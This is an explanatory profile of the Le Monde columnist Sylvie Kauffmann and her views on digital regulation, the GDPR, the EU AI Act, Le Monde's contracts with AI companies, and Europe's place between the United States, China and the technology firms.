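# Sylvie Kauffmann on artificial intelligence, geopolitics and regulation

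## Who is Sylvie Kauffmann, and how does she come to write about technology?

Sylvie Kauffmann is a French journalist who writes on foreign affairs for the daily Le Monde, where she is also editorial director. She joined the paper in the late 1980s, reported for it from Eastern Europe, the United States and Asia, and in 2010 became the first woman to run its newsroom. She usually writes about Russia, the United States and European Union politics, and she comes to digital technology through these subjects and through the internet's effect on journalism. She trained in law, political science and journalism, so she writes about artificial intelligence with political judgement and long experience as a reporter, but without technical expertise.

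Kauffmann's years as a columnist have coincided with Europe's attempt to regulate digital technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which she has defended, has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose and adds rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments also discuss AI at international summits. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and Paris hosted one in February 2025.

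### Reporting under communism

Kauffmann gives the fullest account of her career in *Le débat d'idées est essentiel dans une démocratie* (Chapelain, 2021), a long interview for the French journal Hermès that covers four decades of her work. She decided to become a journalist during a year in Spain, where she taught French and English and watched a free press emerge, including El País. After journalism school in Paris, she joined the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which sent her to London in 1980.

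Kauffmann had meant to specialise in Latin America, but a summer replacement job in Warsaw in 1984 changed that. General Jaruzelski, Poland's military ruler, had just declared an amnesty, and she watched political prisoners leave Rakowiecka prison one by one after two and a half years inside. The first thing they said, she recalled, was "I will continue". Some months later the political police murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest close to the Solidarity movement, and AFP sent her back to cover his funeral. She spent seven months of 1985 in New Caledonia, then reached Moscow in the spring of 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster.

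Warsaw Security Forum's *Sylvie Kauffmann* dates her move to Le Monde to 1987, while Wilson Center's *Sylvie Kauffmann* dates it to 1988. Her own account explains both dates. In 1987 Jacques Amalric, the head of Le Monde's foreign desk, offered her the Eastern Europe beat. She accepted reluctantly, and managed to stay in Moscow until spring 1988 by moving to the paper's bureau there. She then covered Eastern Europe until 1993, through the collapse of the Soviet bloc.

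Kauffmann says those years taught her to doubt. A correspondent in the communist world had to find things out alone, take nothing as given and ask of every source, "why is he telling me this?" She gives the example of her search for the graves of firefighters killed at Chernobyl. She had read in a Soviet newspaper that they were buried in Moscow, but the paper did not give the place. There was no accurate map of the city, foreigners could not travel beyond a 40-kilometre limit, and the police could identify her car by its number plates. She drove around for a day until she found the cemetery, where fresh graves bore twelve names but no mention of the men's occupation or how they had died. The state was hiding its failures, even when people had acted heroically.

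She added that doubt must stop short of paranoia, and that it did not work equally well everywhere. The line between truth and lies was fairly clear in Poland, but in Romania, during and after the 1989 revolution, she could no longer tell who was telling the truth. The situation she later described in Western democracies is closer to Romania's.

### The internet, seen from a newsroom

Kauffmann lived in the United States from 1993 to August 2001, three years in Washington and five in New York, while the internet was spreading from universities and offices into ordinary homes. When she describes that period, she talks mainly about politics, the death penalty and how little standing a French newspaper had in Washington, where European correspondents had to band together to get an interview with a senator. She told Chapelain that the early internet fascinated her and other journalists because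 it made research so much easier. Then they noticed that their readers had it too. Le Monde's readers, many of them teachers and researchers, began to challenge what she called the journalists' monopoly of knowledge. She thought this was healthy because it brought the profession down from its pedestal.

Kauffmann sees social media differently. She said that nobody is in charge there any more, that there are no rules, and that citizens suffer from this more than journalists do. Her view again drew on experience in the United States. On a visit to Washington during Donald Trump's first presidency, she watched Fox News before going to bed and CNN when she got up, and found that their accounts of the same events had nothing in common. She concluded that the country lived in two parallel worlds of information, each with an audience that seldom looked at the other. She thought then that France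 had not reached that point, but by 2021 she believed it was heading there.

Her interest in technology starts from this worry about shared facts. At Le Monde, she said, journalists may hold quite different opinions, but they agree that facts come first and that someone must verify them. But part of the public never sees this work, or sees it and assumes that the paper is lying. She compared the problem to a wall of credibility and quoted Barack Obama's remark that a democracy cannot function if its citizens cannot tell true from false. She formed this view before generative AI reached the general public, when she was troubled by fake documentaries and false stories shared on social networks. A weakness of this view, which she partly acknowledged, is that careful reporting may persuade only those who already trust it. She did not say how a newspaper might reach the others.

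Kauffmann used Twitter (now X) to follow events and find information, and tried not to express opinions there. She explained that users identified her as a Le Monde journalist and that the paper asked its staff to hold back. She avoided polemics and never replied. She did not mind sharp debate if it rested on argument, but she regarded the "culture of the clash" as the culture of social networks. Her posts are therefore a poor guide to what she thinks about AI, and a link she shares there is not an endorsement.

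Between her American years and the interview, Kauffmann was directly responsible for digital technology for a time. After several years in Paris, she was posted to South-East Asia in 2006. Normandie pour la Paix, a French peace forum, says she worked as a senior reporter based in Singapore until 2009. She took over Le Monde's newsroom in 2010. The paper had launched its website in the late 1990s with a team in separate premises. Éric Fottorino, who appointed her, had moved that team into the main building in 2009, but it worked behind a badge-controlled door on the third floor and valued its independence. Kauffmann had to bring the two newsrooms together without using the word "merge", because the web journalists dreaded being absorbed into what she called the old machine.

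She went to see how the Financial Times and the Polish daily Gazeta Wyborcza had handled the same problem, then spent a month working inside the web team. Shared structures followed slowly. She considered the outcome a success but credited much of it to money that arrived after the paper changed owners. She was also frank about the drawbacks for correspondents. They had once filed in the evening for the next day's paper, but now had to "feed the machine" several times a day and be agency reporter, analyst and feature writer at once.

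A second experiment gave her direct experience of how fragmented Europe's single market is. In 2012 Le Monde joined The Guardian, Süddeutsche Zeitung, El País, La Stampa and Gazeta Wyborcza in a joint supplement called Europa. The editors found that they shared a journalistic culture and gained from one another's angles. But each article had to be translated from its author's language, and the supplement didn't attract the advertisers they had hoped for in the six countries. She said there was no European advertising market.

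### Where her opinions appear

Kauffmann is editorial director and foreign affairs columnist at Le Monde, according to *Sylvie Kauffmann* (April 2025), a profile by the Lennart Meri Conference, an Estonian security forum. She writes a weekly column on world affairs. In 2010–11 she held a different post, editor-in-chief ("directrice de la rédaction"), which some English profiles translate as managing editor. She became a contributing opinion writer for the international edition of The New York Times in autumn 2013, according to Kyiv Post's *Sylvie Kauffmann*. That role seems to have ended, since the Warsaw Security Forum describes it in the past tense while calling her a regular contributor to the Financial Times. She also wrote *Les Aveuglés* (2023), a book on how Paris and Berlin left the way open to Russia.

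Kauffmann takes part in L'Esprit public, a discussion programme on the public radio station France Culture. She values it because guests prepare, listen and answer one another. She gives her own opinions there, but since they are spoken, they deserve a little less weight than a text she had time to revise.

Le Monde launched its English edition in 2022. According to the paper, the AI tool DeepL produces a first translation, professional translators review it, and English-speaking journalists edit the result. The French text of Kauffmann's columns is therefore more reliable when the exact wording matters.

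Her signed columns are also easy to confuse with Le Monde's unsigned editorials. A signed column (in French, "chronique") expresses only her own views, while an unsigned editorial states the newspaper's position. Kauffmann has very probably written some of the editorials too. Transatlantic Leadership Network's *Sylvie Kauffmann* lists her as "Leader Writer" as well as columnist, and a leader, in British usage, is an unsigned editorial. In the Hermès interview, she also spoke as one of the Paris editorial writers who supplied copy during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

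Nobody outside Le Monde can tell which of its editorials Kauffmann wrote. Even if they could, an editorial writer presents the newspaper's collective position and may make arguments that she would put differently, or not make at all, under her own name. An editorial praising the AI Act or attacking an American technology company is therefore evidence of the newspaper's views rather than hers. The same is true of statements by the newspaper's management, some of which directly concern AI.

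### Le Monde's AI contracts and Xavier Niel's investments

Le Monde, Kauffmann's employer, does business with several of the companies that a columnist on technology and power would have to discuss. In March 2024 it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, and called it the first between a French media organisation and a major AI company. OpenAI may use the paper's articles, but not its photographs or news-agency copy, to train its models and answer users' questions. Those answers include a logo, a link and the titles of the articles they draw on. In return the paper receives revenue it called "significant" and may build its own tools with OpenAI's technology.

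The same announcement openly listed dangers, including the plundering of articles, the mass production of false information and the loss of readers to platforms that answer every question themselves. Management described these risks as "probably fatal for our industry" and presented the contract as a way to get paid and set a precedent. It also promised that the deal would not hinder journalists who investigate AI companies, including OpenAI. Because management has an interest in the deal, only the paper's coverage can confirm that promise.

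Le Monde signed two more contracts in 2025, with Perplexity in May and Meta in December. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, may use the paper's content in its answers, and Le Monde uses Perplexity's technology to develop new products, according to The Star's *France's Le Monde enters into content partnership with AI startup Perplexity* (2025). Brooker (2026) reported in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* that the Perplexity contract does not cover training. Meta's AI assistant now uses news from Le Monde and other outlets and links to their sites.

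Le Monde shares 25% of its revenue from the three contracts with its journalists, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told Brooker that every staff journalist would receive a yearly bonus from them. If Kauffmann is on staff, as her title suggests, she would receive it on the same terms as her colleagues. Outsiders cannot work out the size of the bonus because the agreements are confidential, as Columbia Journalism Review's *A Battle over Donations in French Journalism* noted. By Dreyfus's figures, digital subscribers brought in €72 million in 2025, less than the estimated €81 million cost of the 570-person newsroom, so the income from the contracts is welcome.

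Some independent French outlets have criticised the contracts for making the press dependent on platforms. Dreyfus disputes that refusing the contracts would make Le Monde more independent. His argument has some merit, since a newspaper that loses money is exposed to pressure from its owners. But a paper that signs such contracts may still come to rely on companies it has to report on.

The other connection is Xavier Niel, the founder of the French telecoms group Iliad. In September 2010, while Kauffmann was editor-in-chief, the Autorité de la concurrence (2010), France's competition regulator, cleared him, Pierre Bergé and Matthieu Pigasse to take joint control of Le Monde. Internal shareholders, including the journalists' company, kept the power to block certain decisions, and the terms guaranteed editorial independence. Early in 2011 Kauffmann applied for the top post of director, but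 the three owners chose someone else.

Niel has since become one of the most active investors in French AI:

- In November 2023 Iliad founded Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory for open AI research, together with the shipping company CMA CGM and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, as Kyutai (2023) announced. Iliad's initial contribution was €100 million, according to Mobile Europe.
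- In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, Iliad promised €3 billion for data centres and computing power. Reuters' *Iliad to invest $3.1 billion to boost AI infrastructure in Europe* (2025) also reported a partnership to offer the chatbot of Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, to Iliad's 15.5 million French subscribers.
- In May 2026 Iliad and its cloud company Scaleway joined a French bid to host an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing site under an EU programme. The bidders' statement, which EDF (2026) published, called for computing power that is "available, affordable and sovereign".
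- Niel is also among the backers of AMI Labs, the company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, by BeBeez's list of investors.

Niel no longer holds his Le Monde shares in his own name, so it is out of date to call him simply the owner of the newspaper, as people often do. In 2021 he started the Fund for Press Independence, a non-profit, which later bought 99.9% of the holding company for his press interests and so became an indirect shareholder of the newspaper group, as TheWrap's *Le Monde Acquired by Press Protection Endowment Fund* reported. The chair of a parliamentary inquiry described the transfer in the same terms when Niel testified in April 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 60* (2026).

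None of this shows that the contracts or Niel's business interests have affected what Kauffmann writes. In the Hermès interview, she did credit Niel with driving the investment in digital innovation that followed the change of ownership, and she welcomed the hiring that the new money made possible. The interview was in 2021, before Kyutai existed and before Le Monde signed contracts with OpenAI, Perplexity or Meta.

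## What has she argued about regulating digital technology and AI?

In 2014 Google invited Kauffmann to join a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the right to be forgotten, which lets people have a search engine drop certain results for their name. The council's joint report of February 2015 does not show which parts she argued for. Six years later, in the interview with Chapelain, she defended the GDPR and worried about what social media were doing to democracy.

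### Google's advisory council

The right to be forgotten goes back to a dispute over an old debt. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two legally required notices about the repossession of Mario Costeja González's property. Years later they still came up prominently when anyone searched Google for his name. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove the links. It held that people could ask for this when information about them was inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant, outdated or excessive, but that the search engine had to weigh each request against other rights, including the freedom of the press. The newspaper could keep the notices on its website.

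Google thus became the first judge of every request. Google said that people were asking it to remove serious criminal records, embarrassing photos, decades-old allegations and negative press stories, and that it wanted advice on the principles to apply. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher on the council, reported in *Should You Have The Right To Be Forgotten On Google?* (2015) that Google had received about 210,000 requests by early 2015 and granted about 40% of them. Other members included Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister. Kauffmann was the only member from a newspaper. The council held seven consultations around Europe between September and November 2014.

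Its main task was to advise Google on how to strike the balance in individual cases, and it proposed four criteria. The first was the person's role in public life, since the public has a stronger claim to know about a politician than about a private citizen. The others were whether the type of information favours privacy or the public interest, who published it, and whether it still matters given how much time has passed.

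These criteria are sensible, but they don't decide the hard cases. Peggy Valcke, a Belgian law professor on the council, gave an LSE blog the example of someone who plans to stand for election and wants to get rid of old blog posts supporting an ideology they no longer hold. That person has no public role yet, so she suggested asking whether the information is in the general interest. In *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten*, the German lawyer Härting (2015) found every criterion convincing but complained that the council had not ranked them. The council treated public health as a strong reason to keep a link and falsehood as a strong reason to remove it, so he asked what Google should do with an article about public health that contains false information. He noted that falsehood would settle the matter in German law.

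The council also recommended that Google notify publishers when it removes links to their pages, as far as the law allows, and give them a way to challenge bad decisions. Floridi would have liked a firmer recommendation. He thought publishers should have the right to know and to appeal, even though a publisher that learns of a removal could republish the material in a form that gets around it. The question directly concerned newspapers such as Le Monde, but the published accounts don't show what Kauffmann said about it in the council's discussions.

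### Should removal reach beyond Europe?

The most disputed question was how far a removal should extend. The council's majority recommended removing links from all European versions of Google, such as google.fr and google.de, but not from google.com or other versions outside Europe. It accepted that worldwide removal might protect people more completely. According to IAPP's *Google advisors recommend limited RTBF scope*, it weighed this against the right of people elsewhere to find information that is lawful in their own countries, and the danger that repressive governments would cite the precedent to justify censorship.

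Floridi wanted link removals to apply less widely than the majority did. He argued that a French woman gains almost everything she can when Google removes a link from google.fr, because over 95% of searches in Europe take place on local versions, and that anyone determined to find the information will use a search engine based outside Europe anyway. He also saw no good answer to a Brazilian investor who asked why a European court should decide what a Brazilian search engine may show.

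The 95% figure is weaker than it looks. Google repeated throughout the hearings that only 5% of European users switch to google.com, but a review on an LSE blog pointed out that this covers all searches, not just searches for a person's name. Someone checking up on a job applicant has more reason to switch than someone looking for a recipe. European regulators also saw little sense in removing a link that remained one click away on google.com. CMSWire's *Google, EU on Collision Course Over So-Called Right to Forget*, written in France by a reporter who was using google.com, described the recommendation as close to a publicity stunt.

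Five of the eight members added dissenting opinions, while Kauffmann, Floridi and Valcke added nothing. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger wanted removal to apply worldwide. Wales opposed the whole legal arrangement, in which, he wrote, "a commercial company is forced to become the judge" of basic rights. He called on the European Parliament to introduce proper judicial oversight.

Kauffmann did not record a dissent, but she may have made concessions rather than fully agreed with the report. Floridi says that he asked all the members to try to agree and not to use their option to dissent, and that some of them did as he asked. He signed without dissenting, although he preferred national removal and stronger rights for publishers. Kauffmann accepted, at least as a compromise, a report that kept the right to be forgotten but confined it to Europe.

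Critics also attacked the council's independence. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, objected that Google had selected the panel and said of the territorial limit, "They got it wrong", eWeek reported. The Conversation's *Google’s lip service to privacy* carried the broader charge that the answers reflected Google's agenda. The members replied that they had received only expenses and had signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement with the company, according to The Next Web's *Google’s advisory committee says no to global right to be forgotten* (2015).

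That reply deals with money but not with selection, since a company can influence advice by choosing whom to ask. Still, Google had picked at least one person who rejected its position on worldwide removal and several others who would not sign without reservations. Constellation Research's *The Google Advisory Council*, by a supporter of the right to be forgotten, criticized the council on different grounds, arguing that an expert committee may not have reached a conclusion if most of its members dissent.

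The report had no legal force, and the question of where Google had to remove links went to court. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove links from all versions of its search engine and fined it €100,000 when it did not comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Google challenged the decision before France's Council of State, which referred the matter to the EU court. In 2019 the court ruled that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google had to remove links from the versions for all member states and, where necessary, take steps to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions. National authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights at stake. The ruling came close to the council majority's position, but the court took seriously the objection that a user in Paris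 could open google.com.

### Her defence of the GDPR

Kauffmann raised the GDPR herself in the 2021 interview, while she and Chapelain were discussing whether Europe has a story to tell about itself. She had written a column on the subject that June. She thought the old story of reconciliation between France and Germany was no longer enough because younger people saw it as distant history. She wanted a story that explained what a united Europe could offer, such as the GDPR, and not only what it had to defend itself against.

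Kauffmann conceded that Europe is "unfortunately" less good at technological innovation than the United States and some other countries, and said it had to make innovation an ambition and part of its story. But she considered Europe very good at drawing up standards, and regarded the GDPR as a very European form of protection. According to her, many people in the American technology sector think the Europeans are right, yet the idea that such rules kill innovation took hold. She blamed Europeans for this, saying they should have counter-attacked quickly and made their own case for data protection.

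She thought they should have argued that Europeans do not want to kill technological power, but do not want it to control or outrun them either, and that citizens should stay masters of the tools. She thought this idea was splendid and should be an example to the rest of the world, but said Europe had great difficulty promoting it.

The GDPR puts some of this into practice. People can ask a company what data it holds about them, have errors corrected and, in certain cases, have the data deleted. The right to be forgotten now rests on the same law. But being master of a tool could mean much more, such as understanding how it reaches a decision or having a European alternative to it, and Kauffmann did not say how much control she had in mind.

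Her explanation of why the hostile story prevailed is also incomplete. She did not name any of the Americans who agreed with Europe or discuss what the GDPR costs European companies. If those costs are high, the story may have spread partly because it was true, and a better campaign would not have been enough to counter it.

### Do European rules hold back European companies?

Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, is an especially credible critic of the GDPR because he can hardly be accused of hostility to the EU. He says that the law has raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with the United States, and that radically simplifying it is one of their clearest demands. The cost matters because a company with more data can build a better service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Google and its peers already had this advantage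 when the GDPR came into force, and they can afford large legal departments. A small European rival has to meet many of the same requirements with far less money. On this view, the GDPR may end up protecting the American giants that Europeans had in mind when they wrote it.

The opposing view is that other problems hold European AI back more than regulation does. Csernatoni (2025), a researcher at the think tank Carnegie, argues that the EU's recent turn towards deregulation risks giving up democratic safeguards without dealing with these systemic problems, including markets divided by country and language and a shortage of capital for companies that need to grow. Kauffmann's experience fits this view better than it fits Draghi's. Language barriers and the lack of a European advertising market held back the Europa supplement, and new money helped Le Monde succeed online, while data protection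 law played no part in either account.

Some defenders of the GDPR go further and say that weakening it would help the technology giants. Riekeles and Ryan (2025), in *The EU has let US tech giants run riot*, complained that the European Commission had failed to apply EU laws on these companies, or had delayed them, for fear of offending Donald Trump. They warned that the Commission's plans to weaken data protection would harm European innovators and entrench American power. This is plausible because the GDPR limits a company's freedom to collect data for one purpose and use it for another. A company that runs a search engine, an email service and a video site has more to gain from lifting that limit than a start-up with one product.

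Draghi's figure is evidence that the GDPR imposes costs on companies, but it does not show how many European companies would have become large without the regulation. Simpler rules could help small companies and still leave them with too few customers and investors. Kauffmann was therefore right to resist the claim that regulation kills innovation, but her answer would be stronger if she admitted that badly designed rules can slow innovation.

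The story Kauffmann described in 2021 had taken hold in public debate, and by 2026 it was part of an American government campaign. Velliet (2026) describes a systematic effort by the second Trump administration to deregulate technology in both the United States and Europe, with warnings about stifled innovation, competition from China and "censorship". Europeans who want to make the counter-argument Kauffmann called for now face a government that can retaliate.

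### Social media and the loss of shared facts

In the interview, Kauffmann was most troubled that the public had divided into groups that no longer accept the same facts, a problem data protection does little about. She had seen the division in American cable news, and in June 2021 she said on L'Esprit public that France too had two universes that did not talk to each other.

She worried that social networks amplified channels such as CNews, a French news channel, and did not blame the networks alone. CNews, she said, was "not exactly Fox News" and still had a limited audience, and in theory French law and the broadcasting regulator offered some protection. A regulator can discipline a broadcaster, but it has much less control over the clips and claims that users share with people who never watch the channel.

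Looking ahead to the 2022 presidential election, she said Le Monde would examine the candidates' programmes carefully, but she feared that this would convince only people who already agreed, while other voters went on believing misleading promises. In the interview she quoted, Obama had also said that the free market of ideas stops working when people cannot tell true from false.

She thought Joe Biden's victory in 2020 had not solved this problem, and it disturbed her that Americans had almost forgotten it. She observed that losing his social media accounts had reduced Trump's reach, but she did not say whether private companies should be able to silence a former president. Wales had raised a similar question about Google and the right to be forgotten.

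Kauffmann held technology only partly responsible. Citing the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2021*, she noted that trust in radio and traditional media had risen, but that young people were increasingly willing to accept partisan news. She saw the same tendency among young French journalists, some of whom thought a reporter could also be an activist, and she wanted the profession to debate it. She said social networks "certainly" had an influence, because everyone gives an opinion there, but that journalists had not yet properly thought through the networks' effects on news and democracy. She expected the present disorder to pass but did not explain how.

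Kauffmann proposed no law on platforms in the interview, and her account suggests why a law's effect would be limited. Although rules can make a platform slow the spread of a false story, they cannot make people believe a newspaper they are convinced is lying to them.

### The AI Act

No signed column by Kauffmann on the AI Act or the pressure to loosen EU digital law was available, though she may well have written some. Her defence of the GDPR does not show what she thinks of the Act, because the two laws do different things. The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, while the AI Act places duties on the companies that make and use AI systems, including systems that handle no personal data. The Commission had already proposed the Act when she spoke to Chapelain in 2021, but she did not mention it.

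The Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market and fining their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in November 2025 it proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Voxeurop's *IA-pocalyptique* describes an EU caught between the need to regulate AI and the wish to become one of its main producers.

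## How does she see Europe's position between the United States, China and the large technology companies?

Kauffmann thinks Europe can no longer count on American protection, and that it decides too slowly to defend its interests well against larger powers. She came to doubt American protection gradually, between Donald Trump's first term and the start of his second. She explained her view of Europe's slow decision-making to Chapelain in 2021. She treats the owners of technology companies as part of American power. The texts discussed here are about alliances, war and trade, and none deals directly with AI, but her argument is relevant to how risky it is for Europe to rely on American technology.

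### The rivalry between Washington and Beijing

Kauffmann discussed Trump's first term in France-Amérique's *Trump Has Done Everything He Can to Weaken the E.U.* (2020), an interview that took place before the result of that year's election. She said relations between Europe and the United States had started to deteriorate before Trump, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq War, and that American priorities had shifted under Barack Obama. Trump then gave France a stronger motive to work for European autonomy. President Emmanuel Macron kept talking to him but won no concessions, and cooperation against terrorism was one of the few areas that went well.

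She thought China's rise had changed the setting and that Trump had handled it badly. He had not tried to keep Europe on his side "in his war with Beijing". He was dismissive of NATO and did all he could to weaken the EU.

On technology, however, the first Trump administration did want and need Europe's help on some matters. It lobbied European governments hard to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. It also pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes. But it asked for this help while putting tariffs on European steel, which is closer to Kauffmann's account. No signed column of hers on Huawei has been found, so it is unknown whether she thought Europe should have agreed.

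She expected that Joe Biden, if he won, would try to repair relations, "but things will not be the same as before". Four years later she judged the results harshly. Her Le Monde column of 5 February, *Faut-il traiter les Etats-Unis non plus comme un concurrent...* (Kauffmann, 2025), begins with a meeting in Washington in March 2024. A small group of European experts asked senior American officials who might take part in any talks on Ukraine. The officials mentioned Russians, Americans, Ukrainians and perhaps the Chinese, but not Europeans, and did not seem to realise that this might shock their guests. The "docile" guests let nothing show.

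Kauffmann granted that Biden was better company than Trump, and that without massive American aid in 2022 Russia would have swallowed Ukraine. But she counted the slights that Europe had put up with from his administration:

- the Aukus defence pact with Australia and Britain, which she called a stab in France's back;
- the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which Washington decided without consulting the European forces there;
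- the Inflation Reduction Act, a "gigantic protectionist plan" that ended up drawing European industry to the United States;
- a hesitant strategy in Ukraine, which Europeans had to follow although it prolonged the war.

Japan fared no better, although it is an American ally. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden opposed Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in the name of "national security", an argument that American presidents had mostly used to stop Chinese buyers.

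Then Trump returned, "stronger, madder", and governed by what Kauffmann called the law of the strongest. Europeans told themselves that he was not mad enough to seize Greenland from Denmark, a loyal NATO member, until his stormy telephone call with the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, convinced them otherwise. Kauffmann wrote that Europe could no longer remain in denial and had to stop behaving like a rabbit in the headlights.

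The question in Kauffmann's headline comes from Olivier Schmitt, a professor of war studies in Denmark. Two days earlier, he had asked at the Sorbonne whether NATO was becoming a new Warsaw Pact, the alliance through which the Soviet Union imposed its will on its members by force. He said that Europe should perhaps treat the United States as an adversary and no longer as a competitor. Kauffmann called this question dizzying and did not answer it. She observed that few European leaders were willing even to think about it, least of all in countries such as Poland, which see the United States as the power that freed them from the Warsaw Pact.

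The answer matters a great deal for technology. Europe can buy cloud computing from a competitor and worry only about the price, because a competitor wants to keep its customers, but an adversary might cut off the service, or threaten to, in a dispute about something else.

Between the two interviews and the column, Kauffmann's view changed mainly in degree. During Trump's first term she already supported greater European autonomy, or at least understood France's reasons for it, and she had predicted that Biden would not restore the old relationship. The threat to an ally's territory was new in 2025. She had also told Chapelain in 2021 that Europe and the United States had the same democratic values, though Europe added the welfare state and a sense of social solidarity. In June 2025 the Financial Times introduced one of her columns by saying that the principles behind what the Trump administration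 calls "western civilisation" differ on the two sides of the Atlantic. The introduction to another column, that April, described Europe as "alone and betrayed by its most important ally". Editors usually write such lines, so they are only a rough guide to her argument.

China has a much smaller part in the 2025 column. It might have a seat at talks about a European war, and it can watch the Western allies quarrel. Kauffmann quoted Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, on the "cruel paradox" that allies were in conflict just as Europe faced Russian aggression and Chinese expansion. She noted that European leaders were looking for trade beyond the United States, but did not suggest that they move closer to Beijing.

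### The political power of technology company owners

Her most direct remark about the owners of technology companies is in the same column, where she wrote that Europeans were rubbing their eyes at the triumphal parade of "the new oligarchy of the 'tech bros'". She named nobody, but two weeks earlier Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg had sat in places of honour at Trump's inauguration.

"Oligarchy" is a loaded word from Kauffmann, who reported from Moscow, and her phrase could describe either of two arrangements. In Russia in the 1990s, very rich men had great influence over a weak government. Under Vladimir Putin, they kept their fortunes by staying obedient. If the owners of the American technology companies resemble the first group, Europe should expect Washington to fight any EU rule that cuts into their profits. If they resemble the second, a president could order them to use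 their services against Europe.

Musk had already shown that a technology company's owner could try to influence European politics on his own account. On 6 January 2025 Macron accused him of supporting "a new reactionary international" and of intervening directly in elections, including Germany's, as Malingre and Ricard (2025) reported in *Face à Elon Musk et ses ingérences, les Européens désunis* for Le Monde. Macron had earlier cultivated good relations with Musk, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had said nothing. Kauffmann complained of this kind of timidity a month later, but the report is by two of her colleagues, and no signed column of hers about Musk's campaign has been found.

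On 11 February, six days after her column appeared, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He attacked European regulation and complained about the legal costs that the GDPR, which Kauffmann had defended, imposes on smaller companies. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states. He was in effect asking Europe to loosen its rules for American companies and keep its distance from Chinese ones.

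The United States then refused to sign the summit's final declaration, the first international document that governments had drafted since Trump's return, according to Worldcrunch. The non-binding declaration called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Britain did not sign either. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French think tank Ifri, found the American refusal predictable because "inclusive and sustainable AI" was not among the administration's priorities. Britain's refusal surprised her more, because the declaration from its own summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 had roughly similar aims.

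Roucy-Rochegonde also spoke of American "oligarchs", and was more specific than Kauffmann. She said the heads of the big technology companies were pushing an agenda against both regulation and Europe, and that Vance's speech was part of it. That is plausible, but the refusal to sign is weak evidence for it. An administration that dislikes regulation on principle could have refused without prompting from Silicon Valley, and Britain also refused, under a Labour government with no comparable circle of technology owners around it.

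Rivalry with China also gives the owners influence, even over politicians who distrust them. Governments widely believe that leadership in AI will decide which country dominates the century, so they hesitate to restrain the companies they rely on to win. Any company facing a new rule can argue that the rule would help Beijing.

No signed column by Kauffmann on the Paris summit has been found. On the day Vance spoke, the Financial Times published her column "Trump is forcing Europe to a reckoning on Ukraine". She wrote twelve columns for the paper between August 2024 and November 2025. Most of their headlines concern Ukraine, Trump or French politics, and none mentions AI or a technology company. She seems to have seen the power of the technology owners as one sign of a wider break with Washington, and the war as the more urgent one.

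### Europe's slowness and its dependence

Kauffmann was critical of Europe before she became alarmed about the United States. To explain this criticism to Chapelain, she described a dinner in Minsk, Belarus, during a study trip with the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. About a dozen European ambassadors and the American ambassador attended. The German, the Latvian, the Swede and the Vatican's envoy each saw something different in Belarus because of their own history and training, yet their views converged. She thought Europe was lucky, and doubted that representatives of Arkansas, California and Texas would have offered the same range of views.

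But the American had the advantage in acting, because he did not need the unanimous consent of fifty states. She said that China, the United States and Russia all decide foreign policy centrally, while Europe's process is "extremely complex and long", which she called a weakness. She said Europe's challenge was to turn its diversity into power.

Kauffmann knew from experience how hard European cooperation was. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, valued Europa, the joint supplement of six newspapers, because one interview could reach readers in six countries. Then the Brexit campaign absorbed The Guardian's team, while the Catalan crisis, the arrival of populists in Italy and a harder political climate in Poland kept other editors busy at home. Eventually, Kauffmann said, only she and her German colleague were still available. The partners still believed in the project, but each had something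 more pressing to do; they had not fallen out. The EU faces the same difficulty whenever a common policy depends on the attention of 27 governments.

Her diagnosis of a divided Europe fits diplomacy better than technology law. The EU generally needs unanimity for foreign policy, but it passed the GDPR and the AI Act under a procedure that gives no single government a veto. In technology, Europe is more divided in its spending. Member states mostly plan their own budgets and buy their own software, so a European supplier has to win over many separate customers, while an American one can start with a huge home market. Kauffmann said in 2021 that Europe had to make innovation one of its ambitions, but she did not say who should pay for it or which technologies should come first.

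Le Monde took up both questions in an unsigned editorial, *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), which cannot be attributed to Kauffmann. Published on 6 June, it welcomed the package of digital sovereignty laws that the Commission had presented three days earlier. The newspaper argued that Europe had for decades used technologies it did not produce, stored its data on servers it did not control and run its public services on software whose rules it did not set. This dependence, it said, exposed Europe to interrupted supplies, cyberattacks and increasingly open political pressure.

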